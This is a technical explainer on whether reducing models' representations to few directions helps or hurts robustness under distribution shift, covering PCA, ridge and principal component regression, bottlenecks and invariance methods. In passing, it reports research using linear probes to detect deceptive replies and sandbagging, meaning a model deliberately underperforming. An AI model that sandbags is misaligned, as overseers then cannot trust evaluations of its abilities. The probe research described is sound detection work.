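# Low-dimensional representations and robustness to distribution shift

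## What is a low-dimensional representation, and what changes in deployment?

A machine-learning model, such as an image classifier or a language model, converts each input into a list of numbers before producing its answer. This list is the model's representation of the input, also called its features or activations. It may contain thousands of numbers, but across many inputs most of the variation is often along a much smaller set of directions. A low-dimensional representation keeps only those directions.

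Models tend to do worse under distribution shift, when the data they receive in use (the deployment distribution) differ from the data they learned from (the training distribution). In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) connect this shift with malfunctions in self-driving systems and errors in clinical ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out that developers often assume training, testing and run-time data all come from one distribution. This assumption fails once a vehicle or robot leaves a controlled setting. Researchers disagree about whether reducing a representation to a few directions makes such failures rarer or more common.

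### Directions in a representation

A representation with d numbers is a point in a space with d axes, one for each unit (artificial neuron) in the layer that produced it. Each input gives one point, and a dataset gives a cloud of points. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes representations in both brains and artificial networks this way.

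A network computes a new representation at every layer, and a language model does so for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers have to pick. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, took layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta, and averaged over the tokens of each reply. Each reply thus became a single vector of 4,096 numbers. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a distribution other than the training one; in-distribution data come from the training one.)

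The shape of the cloud depends on how the numbers vary, individually and together. The variance of one number is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two numbers is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance matrix is a d-by-d table of these variances and covariances. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses it to find the direction along which the cloud spreads most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on until it has d directions. These directions, called principal components (PCs), are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue.

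Suppose a representation has only two numbers, both with mean 0 and variance 5, and their covariance is 4. When plotted, the inputs form a long, narrow cloud tilted at 45 degrees. Along its length, both numbers rise together and the variance is 9. Across its width, one rises as the other falls and the variance is 1. The long axis is the first principal component, and it accounts for 9 of the total variance of 10, so its explained variance is 90%. Projecting onto this component moves every point to the nearest point on the long axis. For example, (3, 1) moves to (2, 2), and the difference, (1, −1), is the discarded component. After projection, one number, the position along the axis, represents each input.

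The same procedure works with thousands of numbers. Projecting onto the top k components gives a low-rank summary of k numbers per input, and no other k directions keep more of the variance in the data used to compute the components. PCA doesn't use the correct answers, so the top-ranked direction may be irrelevant to the task. The ranking is also specific to the dataset it was computed from. In deployment, engineers normally keep the directions they computed from training data, even though the new data may be shifted, stretched or rotated. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, call the directions in which training data vary a lot major directions, and those in which they vary little minor directions.

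### Counting the directions that matter

How many directions do the data use? The strict answer is the rank of the covariance matrix, which counts every direction with any variance at all. This is rarely helpful, since a trace of noise is enough to make a direction count. An effective rank is a softer count, and a popular version of it is the participation ratio:

(sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

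If four directions have variances (1, 1, 1, 1), the participation ratio is 4² / 4 = 4. If the variances are (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), it is 1.03² / 1.0003, or about 1.06. Both datasets have a strict rank of 4, but the second lies almost on a line. According to Chun and colleagues, when the participation ratio is γ, the γ largest components typically explain 70–80% of the variance.

Papers use "effective rank" for several formulas, so their figures may not be comparable. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how alike language models' answers are, uses the term for a measure based on entropy and reports the participation ratio separately. Both measures equal 1 when all the variance lies in one direction and d when it is spread evenly over d directions, but the entropy measure responds more to a long tail of small variances.

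Chun and colleagues showed that the usual estimate of the participation ratio is too low when there are few inputs or few units, so a network can look compressed because it was tested on too little data. Under simplifying assumptions, 1 divided by the estimate is roughly 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of units) + 1/(true value). For example, if the true value is 100, measuring it with 200 inputs and 4,000 units gives an estimate of about 66.

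Some papers instead report intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many numbers it takes to locate a point within the cloud, even if the cloud is curved. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates each point, but a participation ratio of 2, because they vary equally in two directions. A low value of one measure does not guarantee a low value of the other.

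### Four meanings of "low-dimensional"

Researchers apply the word to four different things, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

Projecting representations after training does not change the model. An engineer records representations, computes directions and keeps some of them for a later step, as Yoo and Skapars did when they reduced their 4,096 numbers to the top 100 components. The directions can come from a different dataset than the one being projected. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, computed theirs from a language model's replies as it played honest and deceptive characters, then projected other datasets onto the first three. Since the full representation still exists, anyone can inspect the discarded component later.

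Constraining the representation during training changes the model. The designer inserts a layer much narrower than its neighbours, often called a bottleneck, or adds a penalty to the training objective for using many directions. Unlike in PCA, the reduction depends on the correct answers, because the training signal shapes which information is kept. Later layers cannot use information that the narrow layer discards.

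Compression can also arise without such a constraint. In image classifiers trained for a long time, the representations of different pictures from the same class become nearly identical, which is called neural collapse. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as within-class variation vanishing in the final hidden layer. In a ten-class problem, complete collapse would leave ten points, which vary along at most nine directions however wide the layer is.

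A sparse summary makes the list longer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates a representation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, which usually has several times as many entries as the representation has numbers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 32 to 150 active entries per input as typical settings for one common design. Each input therefore has a short description, but different inputs use different entries, so the dictionary as a whole can cover every direction in the space, unlike a projection onto 100 components.

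### What can change

Formally, distribution shift means that the joint probability of inputs and correct answers differs between training and deployment. It can differ in several ways.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but a pedestrian should still be labeled as a pedestrian.

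Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct labels changes. For example, someone who used to delete every mortgage advertisement as junk starts looking for a house and now wants the same emails. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that detecting this kind of shift takes labelled data. If the emails have not changed, neither have the vectors that the model computes from them, so no summary of those vectors, short or long, can reveal that the correct labels are different.

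Class shift occurs when deployment data include categories that were absent from training, such as a new kind of road sign. Hodge and colleagues call this label shift, but Liu and colleagues use that term more broadly for any change in the distribution of answers, such as a known disease becoming more common. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls the appearance of new classes semantic shift.

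A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in training but not in deployment. For example, oxen often stand on green pasture, so a classifier can do well by detecting grass and then fail on one in the desert (*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, 2024). *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) describes trials in which networks meant to recognise pneumonia relied on the metal tokens that different hospitals place in their chest X-rays.

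Spurious correlations overlap with the kinds of shift above, because "spurious correlation" describes what a model learned, whereas covariate, concept and class shift describe how data change. Photographs of cows in the desert are a covariate shift for every cow classifier, but they seriously reduce the accuracy only of classifiers that rely on the grass.

### Measuring what survives

Many experiments on this subject use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's representation while the model itself is kept fixed. The probe multiplies each number in the representation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score, for instance for how likely it is that a reply is deceptive. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes the probe's accuracy as a measure of whether the relevant structure is linearly accessible, separately from whether the full network uses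 it. A probe can therefore succeed even if the information does not affect the model's behaviour.

Researchers use probes to test robustness in two ways. They may train a probe on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another. For class shift, they usually train a new probe on examples of the new classes, since the old classifier has no output for them. The second test is less demanding because the representation only has to still separate the new categories, and researchers train the probe on labelled deployment data that a real system might not have.

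The standard score for a detector is the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two deceptive replies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The deceptive reply scores higher in three of the four deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. A probe that Yoo and Skapars trained on role-played deception reached an AUROC of 0.874 on one set of insider-trading conversations but only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

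AUROC measures only how scores rank cases. If a shift raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but an alarm with a fixed threshold starts going off for harmless cases.

### Two expectations

Reducing a representation to fewer directions should leave a probe fewer accidental patterns to rely on. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can almost always fit its labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Mahadik and Skapars had between 84 and 599 training examples per dataset and several thousand numbers in each representation, so a probe could easily pick up quirks of wording or format. A probe on three directions has only three weights and a constant, so it can't use most such quirks. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) make a related argument for data from an unchanged distribution in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional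 Convergence*. They bound the gap between a trained model's error on a sample and its error on the whole population. The main term of the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the intrinsic dimension of the representation. With 10,000 examples, that factor is about 0.16 for d = 5 and 0.63 for d = 20. Extending the argument to distribution shift requires assuming that the patterns a reduction removes are the ones that would have failed in deployment.

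The opposite expectation is that deployment will need directions that training left unused. Minor directions are those that hardly varied in the training data, but they may vary a great deal later. In their theory of covariate shift, Tang and colleagues treat deployment data that spread widely along the minor directions as a separate case. For example, in a pedestrian detector built from daytime footage, the glint of a reflective strip on a jacket barely varies, so a projection onto the top components deletes it. At night the glint may be the best evidence that someone is on the road, but the detector can no longer recover it. Some experimental work is consistent with this expectation. Chou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training image and video classifiers to keep their features diverse and decorrelated improved performance on out-of-distribution data.

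## When does dropping directions provably reduce error after a shift?

In linear regression, both expectations come true, each under conditions that can be derived exactly. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, using the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data. Here, the inputs are an example's coordinates along the principal components of a representation.

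### One minor direction, kept or dropped

Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated directions. The training data have variance 1 along the major direction and variance λ = 0.01 along the minor one. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, with weight b on the minor direction, plus noise with variance 1. In deployment, the variance along the minor direction becomes τ while the weights stay the same, which makes this a covariate shift. An engineer with n labelled training examples must decide whether the model should use the minor direction.

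If the engineer keeps the direction, the model must estimate b from data that barely vary along it, so a little noise in the labels can change the estimate a lot. On average, the squared gap between the estimated weight and b is about 1/(nλ). For each deployment input, the gap is multiplied by the input's coordinate along the direction, so keeping the direction adds about τ/(nλ) to the squared error. If the engineer drops the direction, its weight is 0, the gap is b, and the added error is τb².

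Dropping is therefore better when

b² < 1/(nλ)

The deployment variance τ appears in both costs and cancels. A larger shift raises the stakes without changing which choice is right. For b = 0.5 and τ = 1, the minor direction adds these amounts to the squared error:

| Training examples | Keep, training distribution | Drop, training distribution | Keep, deployment | Drop, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
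| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

With 100 examples, dropping the direction cuts the deployment error to a quarter. With 10,000 examples, dropping it gives 25 times the error of keeping it, because more data does not improve a model that ignores the direction.

An engineer may not notice the mistake during validation, because held-out data from the training distribution hardly varies along the minor direction. At n = 10,000, dropping that direction raises the validation error from about 1.0001 to 1.0025, but it raises the deployment error from 1.01 to 1.25. Nearly all of the validation error is unavoidable noise in both cases. An engineer who keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance would also discard the minor direction, since the major one alone accounts for that much.

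The cost of keeping a direction is a special case of a formula from Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) inputs and more examples than directions, ordinary regression has a deployment error, beyond the noise in the answers themselves, of

noise variance / (n − d − 1) × sum over the d directions of (deployment variance / training variance)

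In the example with n = 100 and the major direction unchanged, this is 1/97 × (1 + 100), or about 1.04. Almost all of it comes from the minor direction, whose variance grew a hundredfold.

### Ridge regression and principal component regression

That formula no longer holds when directions outnumber examples, as they often do for probes. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, noise included, and the learning method determines which set is used. Tang and colleagues compare two such methods.

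Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty shrinks every weight, especially those on minor directions, because the data provide little evidence about them. With a penalty close to zero, ridge regression returns the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly.

In the version that Tang and colleagues analyse, principal component regression (PCR) computes the top k principal components from half of the training data, then runs ordinary regression on the other half using only those k coordinates. Every direction orthogonal to those components gets a weight of exactly 0.

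Tang and colleagues analyze a training distribution with k major directions and many minor ones. The deployment distribution can have almost any covariance, and its principal components may differ from the training ones. They measure excess error, the squared error beyond what the true weights would give.

Ridge regression does well when deployment inputs stay mostly in the major directions. Before any shift, noise in the n training answers causes an excess error of roughly (k/n + n/R) times the noise variance. R is an effective rank for the minor directions, and it is close to their number if their variances are similar. The k/n term is the error from estimating k weights along the major directions. The n/R term is the error from fitting noise along the minor directions, and it is small when R is much larger than n. The training inputs then span only a small part of the large space of minor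 directions. A new input's component in that space is almost at right angles to that part, so the memorised noise has little effect on its prediction. This is the "benign overfitting" of the paper's title.

A covariate shift multiplies each of the two error terms, k/n and n/R. The multiplier on k/n is the average ratio of deployment variance to training variance along the major directions. The multiplier on n/R depends on the overall size of the deployment variance along the minor directions, not on how that variance is divided among them. With k = 10, n = 1,000 and R = 1,000,000, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.001, so a fivefold rise in variance along the major directions raises the error only to about 0.05. In simulations with multipliers of 5, 25 and 100, the error still fell roughly as 1/n.

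The multipliers can also have opposite effects, so the same shift can reduce one model's error and increase another's. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) studies regression with no penalty when training and deployment data share the same principal components. With 60 training examples, 10 major directions whose variance doubles in deployment, and 100 minor directions whose variance falls to a tenth, the error is 10/60 + 60/100 = 0.77 before the shift and 0.39 after it, up to constant factors. With 10,000 minor directions, the error rises from 0.17 to 0.33. In the paper's experiments on small photographs, blurring, which removes variance, improved a linear classifier's accuracy, while added visual noise, which puts variance into the minor directions, reduced it.

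Ridge regression does badly when deployment inputs spread widely along the minor directions. Tang and colleagues prove this with a training distribution that has k major directions of variance 1 and about √n minor directions of variance about 1/√n. In deployment, every direction has variance 1. The true weights on all the minor directions are 0, so the best model ignores them.

A rough calculation, with all constants set to 1, shows why no penalty works. Let h be the penalty divided by n. Along the major directions, ridge regression shrinks the correct weights by a fraction of about h, which adds about h² to the squared error. Along the minor directions, it fits noise, and the resulting errors in √n separate weights add up to about 1/(nh²), as long as h is well above 1/√n. A stronger penalty increases the first error and reduces the second, but their product is always 1/n, so their sum is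 at least 2/√n. For n = 10,000, the best choice is h = 0.1, which makes each error about 0.01. Tang and colleagues prove the general version, in which the excess error of ridge regression is at least a constant times 1/√n for every penalty. One particular penalty gives an error of order 1/n when deployment stays in the major directions, but when deployment fills the minor ones, its error never shrinks with more training data.

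PCR avoids this trade-off because it gives the minor directions a weight of 0 without shrinking the weights on the major ones. Its excess error in the same example is of order 1/n and has two parts. One is the usual error from estimating k weights. The other arises because PCR estimates the major directions from data and gets them slightly wrong, which lets a little of the minor variance into the model. This second part also shrinks as 1/n if there is a clear gap in variance between the major and minor directions. The bound depends on the gap through the factor (largest variance / gap)². When the major directions have variance 1, this factor is about 1 if the next direction has variance 0.01, and 100 if it has variance 0.9.

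Simulations with 10 major directions agreed with the theory. Each tenfold increase in training data cut the error of PCR by a factor of about 10 and the error of the best ridge penalty by a factor of about 3. The error barely fell with the other ridge penalties that Tang and colleagues tried.

The keep-or-drop rule for a single direction does not depend on τ, but a ridge penalty applies to all directions at once, so the best penalty depends on which directions will matter in deployment. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021), a follow-up to the work by Tripuraneni and colleagues, distinguishes a penalty tuned on unshifted data from one tuned on shifted data, and the two can differ. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) proved that the best penalty under covariate shift can be negative, which enlarges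 weights instead of shrinking them, so an engineer who sees only training data cannot assume that more shrinkage is safer.

### Signal in the minor directions

The guarantee for PCR assumes that the true weights on the minor directions are 0 or close to it. Tang and colleagues also bound the error when this assumption fails, and that bound has two extra terms that don't shrink with more training data. The first, which is usually larger, is the sum of τb² over the discarded directions when those directions are uncorrelated in deployment. This is the same as the error added by dropping a direction in the two-direction example. The second arises because the discarded signal disturbs the estimates of the remaining weights. In the example, it is at most of order 0.0025, while the first is 0.25.

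Tang and colleagues regard signal in the minor directions as nearly impossible to learn when those directions greatly outnumber the examples, in which case PCR loses little by dropping them. The keep-or-drop rule can be applied to their less extreme example for ridge regression, which has n = 10,000 and about 100 minor directions of variance 0.01. In this example, a direction is worth keeping if its weight is above 0.1. Suppose the minor directions have a total squared weight of 1. If this is spread evenly, each weight is exactly 0.1, and keeping a direction gains nothing on average. If it all sits in one direction, keeping that direction adds about 0.01 to the error, while dropping it adds 1. All 100 directions have the same variance, so ranking them by variance cannot identify the one that holds the signal.

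Earlier guarantees for PCR cover a narrower kind of shift. *On Model Identification and Out-of-Sample Prediction of Principal Component Regression* (2020) simulates deployment inputs that have up to five times the training variance, or a differently shaped distribution, but still lie in the same subspace as the training inputs (apart from measurement noise). PCR is robust to these shifts. But the shifts add nothing new to the component that PCR discards, so the simulations do not test cases where accurate prediction at deployment depends on that component.

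Even without a shift, using fewer directions does not always reduce error. *On the Number of Variables to Use in Principal Component Regression* (2019) shows that if the variances fall off slowly from one component to the next, error is lowest when the model uses more components than there are training examples. If they fall off quickly, this happens only when the labels contain no noise. The analysis assumes that the true principal components are known, which makes principal component regression look somewhat better than it would in practice.

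### More features can also help

Tripuraneni and colleagues proved a result that seems to contradict the one about PCR. They studied random feature regression, which passes the inputs through a layer of random, fixed weights and a simple non-linear function, then learns only the weights on the resulting features. Once there are more features than training examples, adding features never increases the error under covariate shift. If the shift is "hard" in their sense, meaning that it moves variance towards directions that varied little in training, adding features also narrows the gap between the errors on shifted and unshifted data, or at least never widens it.

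PCR removes input directions, whereas adding random features does not change which directions a model uses. Each random feature is a mixture of all the input directions, so a model with 10,000 features uses the same input directions as one with 1,000. The larger model's predictions depend less on its particular random weights.

They also differ in which directions they assume carry the signal. Tripuraneni and colleagues draw the true weights at random with the same expected size in every direction, major or minor, so dropping the minor directions would lose real signal. Tang and colleagues put the signal in the major directions, where dropping the rest does no harm. To know which theorem applies, a practitioner has to know how the answer depends on directions that hardly varied in training, and training data provide little evidence about that.

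The proof for random features assumes that the ridge penalty approaches zero and that the inputs have the same total variance in training and deployment. Error rises sharply as the number of features approaches the number of examples, then falls again, so adding features to a small model can make it worse. When label noise is high, the total error can even increase as the shift gets easier.

Under the same assumptions, plotting shifted error against unshifted error for models of different sizes gives a straight line. Its slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. Real image classifiers show a similar pattern, with a slope of 1.37 on greyscale versions of photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set, and 0.95 on a set of easy photographs.

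Low dimension is also not the only way to limit how much a model can fit. Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, considered a model that learns a shared representation from many source tasks and then learns a new target task from few examples. If the shared representation has k dimensions and the original inputs have d, the error on the new task is roughly proportional to

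kd/(number of source examples) + k/(number of target examples)

Learning the target task from scratch would give an error proportional to d/(number of target examples). With d = 1,000, k = 10, a million source examples and 100 target examples, the error is about 0.01 + 0.1 with the shared representation and 10 without it, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Du and colleagues then drop the requirement that the representation be low-dimensional and instead limit the overall size of the weights with the nuclear norm. This norm favours solutions where the tasks share directions, but it doesn't cap the number of directions. Pooling the source data still helps, although the error now falls as one over the square root of the number of examples. A high-dimensional model with constrained weights may share any robustness that a low-dimensional model gets from its limited capacity.

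Their low-dimensional result also requires the source inputs to vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary. The part of the error that comes from the source data grows proportionally as this coverage weakens. Tang and colleagues can allow target inputs to vary in directions the source data barely covered only because the answer does not depend on those directions.

### When the relation itself changes

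All these results assume that the true weights stay fixed. Under concept shift the weights change, and learning the training data better can increase a model's error after the shift. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, analysed ridge regression with the penalty tuned for the training distribution.

Their main result has a simple derivation when all directions have equal variance. Suppose the training weights are scaled to length 1, and the deployment weights have length κ and lie at an angle θ to them. A model with no data predicts 0 and has an error of κ². A model with unlimited data learns the training weights perfectly and has an error of 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ². More data helps only if the second error is smaller, which requires κ cos θ > 1/2. If the weights rotate without changing length, the rotation must be less than 60 degrees.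 If some features keep their effect and the rest become useless, more than half of the signal must survive.

A model learns high-variance (major) directions from little data but needs a lot of data to learn low-variance (minor) ones. Nguyen and colleagues compared two groups of directions whose variances differed by a factor of 10, with half the signal in each group. When the relation changed in the minor directions, the error fell at first as training data increased and the model learned the major directions, then rose as it learned minor patterns that no longer held. When the relation changed in the major directions, the error rose at first, then fell as the model learned the minor patterns, which were still valid.

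In the same setup, with unlimited data and error measured as a share of the total signal, suppose the minor weights drop to 0 in deployment. A full model that uses every direction then has an error of 0.5, and a projected model that uses only the major directions has an error of 0. If the major weights drop to 0 instead, the full model still has an error of 0.5, but the projected model has an error of 1 because it discarded the directions that still carry signal. Dropping minor directions therefore protects against spurious correlations only when the spurious patterns are in those directions. In the earlier example of cows photographed on grass, the grass fills much of the picture, so the spurious pattern could easily be a major direction.

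*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) finds a more severe version of the problem in models that fit their training data exactly, when the inputs have one dominant direction. Normally, a larger variance along that direction can limit the harm from fitting noise. But if the relationship between that direction and the answer changes between training and deployment, a large enough variance makes the overfitting catastrophic.

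### The angle between training and deployment

A model can also learn a projection from its training tasks without anyone imposing one. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, showed this for in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

In their setup, each task is a linear regression with its own hidden weight vector. The prompt contains input-answer pairs generated from that vector, followed by a new input whose answer the model must predict. The weight vectors have d entries, but in training they all lie almost exactly in one r-dimensional subspace. In deployment, they come from another r-dimensional subspace, tilted from the first by an angle θ. The inputs have variance 1 in every direction in both training and deployment, so only the tasks shift.

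For a single simplified attention layer (the component of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the prompt), Kwon and colleagues derived the error exactly in the limit of long prompts:

r sin²θ + noise variance

With r = 5, the first term is 0 when the subspaces coincide, 1.25 at 30 degrees, 2.5 at 45 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees. The trained layer projects its estimate of the hidden vector onto the training subspace and discards the rest. The discarded part has an average squared length of r sin²θ. This is again the error τb², summed over the discarded directions with τ = 1. A longer prompt cannot reduce it, because the layer discards that part however many examples it receives.

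The remedy was to train on more than one subspace. If half the training tasks come from one r-dimensional subspace and half from another at right angles to it, the layer learns to project onto all 2r dimensions. Any subspace at an angle between the two lies inside that larger space, so the error approaches the noise level at every angle, including for tasks not seen in training. The same holds for more than two subspaces, but the guarantee then requires longer prompts. With r = 5 and no noise, the theorem guarantees an extra error below 0.1 with about 540 examples per prompt for two subspaces and about 1,030 for four. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer examples may be enough.

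Kwon and colleagues got matching results from a small version of GPT-2 trained on the same kind of task with d = 20 and r = 5. They also tested curves. After training on a single cosine wave, the model's error rose as the test functions moved towards other waves. After training on three waves separately, it handled unseen mixtures of them. In the linear experiment with two subspaces, the successful model still used only 10 of the 20 dimensions, and it was robust because those 10 covered the deployment tasks. This favours the view that the choice of directions matters more than their number.

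### From linear models to deep networks

These theorems show that using fewer directions can make a model more robust or less robust, even in linear regression. They also show that the effect depends on how much training data there is relative to the variance of each direction, which directions carry the signal, and how much each direction varies at deployment.

A linear probe comes closest to satisfying the theorems' assumptions, but probes usually classify inputs instead of predicting a number, and real representations are not Gaussian. The theorems can help identify what to check, such as whether a discarded direction predicts the answer, but their exact error rates may not carry over.

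These proofs are further from covering a full deep network, which changes its own representation during training, so a direction that is minor early on can become major later. Tang and colleagues take the directions as given, and Tripuraneni and colleagues draw their features at random. Du and colleagues let the model learn its representation, including in a two-layer network, but assume that a good shared representation exists.

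Mallinar and colleagues tested how far their linear results extend by training three-layer networks on synthetic data. When the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, the networks responded to shifts much as the linear model did. When the inputs had fewer, shifts that should have been beneficial under the theory increased the error, though less than shifts that should have been harmful. Widening the networks did not change this, so having more parameters than examples was not enough to produce the linear behaviour. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so it falls in the second case, where the linear theory is unreliable. Larger image networks (ResNets) trained on it behaved like the networks trained on low-dimensional synthetic data.

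Transformers have matched the linear formulas more closely. Nguyen and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on regression problems with 32 inputs and found that its error followed their theory, including the prediction that a longer prompt hurts when the concept shift is strong. The GPT-2 model of Kwon and colleagues also learned regression tasks. These results show that a transformer can learn to behave like a linear method when the problem is linear, but they don't show how one trained on ordinary text responds to a shift.

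## Does forcing a model through a bottleneck make it more robust?

Most of the linear theorems take a model's directions as given, but a bottleneck imposed during training changes them. In several experiments, such bottlenecks have raised accuracy under shift by anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than thirty. But a model with a compressed representation can also appear perfect in training and get every deployment input wrong.

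### Paying for every bit

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 2000. The network should keep whatever predicts the answer and pay for every other bit of information about the input. If X is the input, Z the representation and Y the answer, training minimises

I(X; Z) − β × I(Z; Y)

I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. β is the number of bits about X the designer will let Z keep in order to gain one bit about the answer. If the network computes Z from X without randomness, I(X; Z) equals the entropy of Z, the average number of bits needed to record it.

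Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a small example in which this works. Suppose cows and camels are equally common in a set of photographs, and the animal's shape determines the label. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 90% of the photographs. The network can keep the shape, the background or both:

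| What the network keeps | Bits stored | Bits about the label | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 1.47 | 1 | 0% |
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Background only | 1 | 0.53 | 10% |

For any β above 1, the objective is lowest when the network keeps only the shape. Once it has the shape, encoding the background as well takes another 0.47 bits and adds no information about the label.

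The penalty applies to the number of bits in a representation, not the number of directions. A single direction recorded to many decimal places can hold more bits than ten directions that each hold a yes or no. A penalty on bits therefore need not give a low-rank representation, and a narrow layer may still carry a lot of information. Designers also have to approximate the number of bits. Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of the network's output, which limits its entropy because a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, train an additional model to estimate how many bits it would take to store the representation.

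Ruan and colleagues also explain why penalizing the number of bits a representation stores should remove features that vary between environments, such as different hospitals, cameras or drawing styles. A representation that stores 3 bits can't hold more than 3 bits about which environment an input came from. If 2 of those bits identify the answer, and the answers are equally common in every environment, at most 1 bit is left for the environment. This method doesn't require knowing which environment each training example came from, because the penalty removes all unneeded information.

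The weak point in this argument is that the bottleneck penalizes every bit equally, whether or not the pattern behind it will hold after the distribution shifts. The bottleneck removes the grass because the grass is redundant, but a spurious feature that improves predictions in training is not redundant.

### Why invariance alone can fail

Data from several environments can show which features are unreliable. In invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the designer looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. If grass accompanies 90% of cows at one camera site and 70% at another, a classifier that relies on grass alone should be more confident at the first site. The best classifier then differs between the sites, so IRM rules out a representation that contains only the background.

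IRM fails when the reliable features already determine the label. Code a cow's shape and a grassy background as 1, and a camel's shape and a sandy background as 0. Suppose a classifier computes

3 × shape + 2 × background − 2.5

and answers "cow" when the result is positive. A cow on sand scores 0.5 and a camel on grass scores −0.5, so the classifier labels every photograph correctly at every site. It is therefore optimal in all of them, and IRM accepts it even though it uses the background. More training sites would not help. If deployment brings a background more extreme than any in training, with a value of −0.5, a cow scores −0.5 and the classifier calls it a camel.

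A bottleneck can break ties between classifiers with the same training error. The score above takes four different values and has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while a score based on shape alone takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit, so the bottleneck favors the shape score. Ahuja and colleagues proved that bottlenecked training finds a classifier that works in every environment under these conditions, and that standard training and IRM do not. Their proof assumes a linear model in which the reliable features separate the classes cleanly and the spurious features are a linear function of the reliable ones plus noise.

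It also assumes that the reliable features take no new values in deployment. Ahuja and colleagues showed that every method needs some condition like this in this kind of classification problem. If there is a gap between the training cows and the training camels, many boundaries fit the data equally well, and the data don't show which is right for an animal in the gap.

A bottleneck can also make a model less robust. Suppose the label depends on two reliable yes-or-no features together, and random noise flips 25% of the labels. A spurious feature matches the final label, noise included, 90% of the time in training. Encoding the two reliable features takes 2 bits and gives 25% error, while encoding the spurious feature takes 1 bit and gives 10% error, so the information bottleneck selects the spurious feature. In deployment, that feature might match the label only 10% of the time. IRM rejects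 it if its error rate differs between training environments.

Ahuja and colleagues tested both penalties on four image datasets. Two of them use handwritten digits that the researchers coloured so that colour predicts the label in training but not in testing. In the first, the digit determines the label. In the second, random noise changes some labels before the colouring, so colour carries information that the digit lacks. The other two are Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and a set based on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The figures are accuracy on the shifted test data, in percent:

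| Dataset | Standard training | With bottleneck | With IRM | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, digit determines label | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, noisy labels | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The bottleneck improved on standard training every time, and IRM added the most on the digits with noisy labels, as the theory predicts. In theory, a designer who doesn't know which situation applies should use both penalties, but the combination was less dependable in practice. On a synthetic version of the cow-and-camel problem with six training environments, the error was 2% with the bottleneck alone, 46% with IRM alone, and 43% with both. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help in cases like this.

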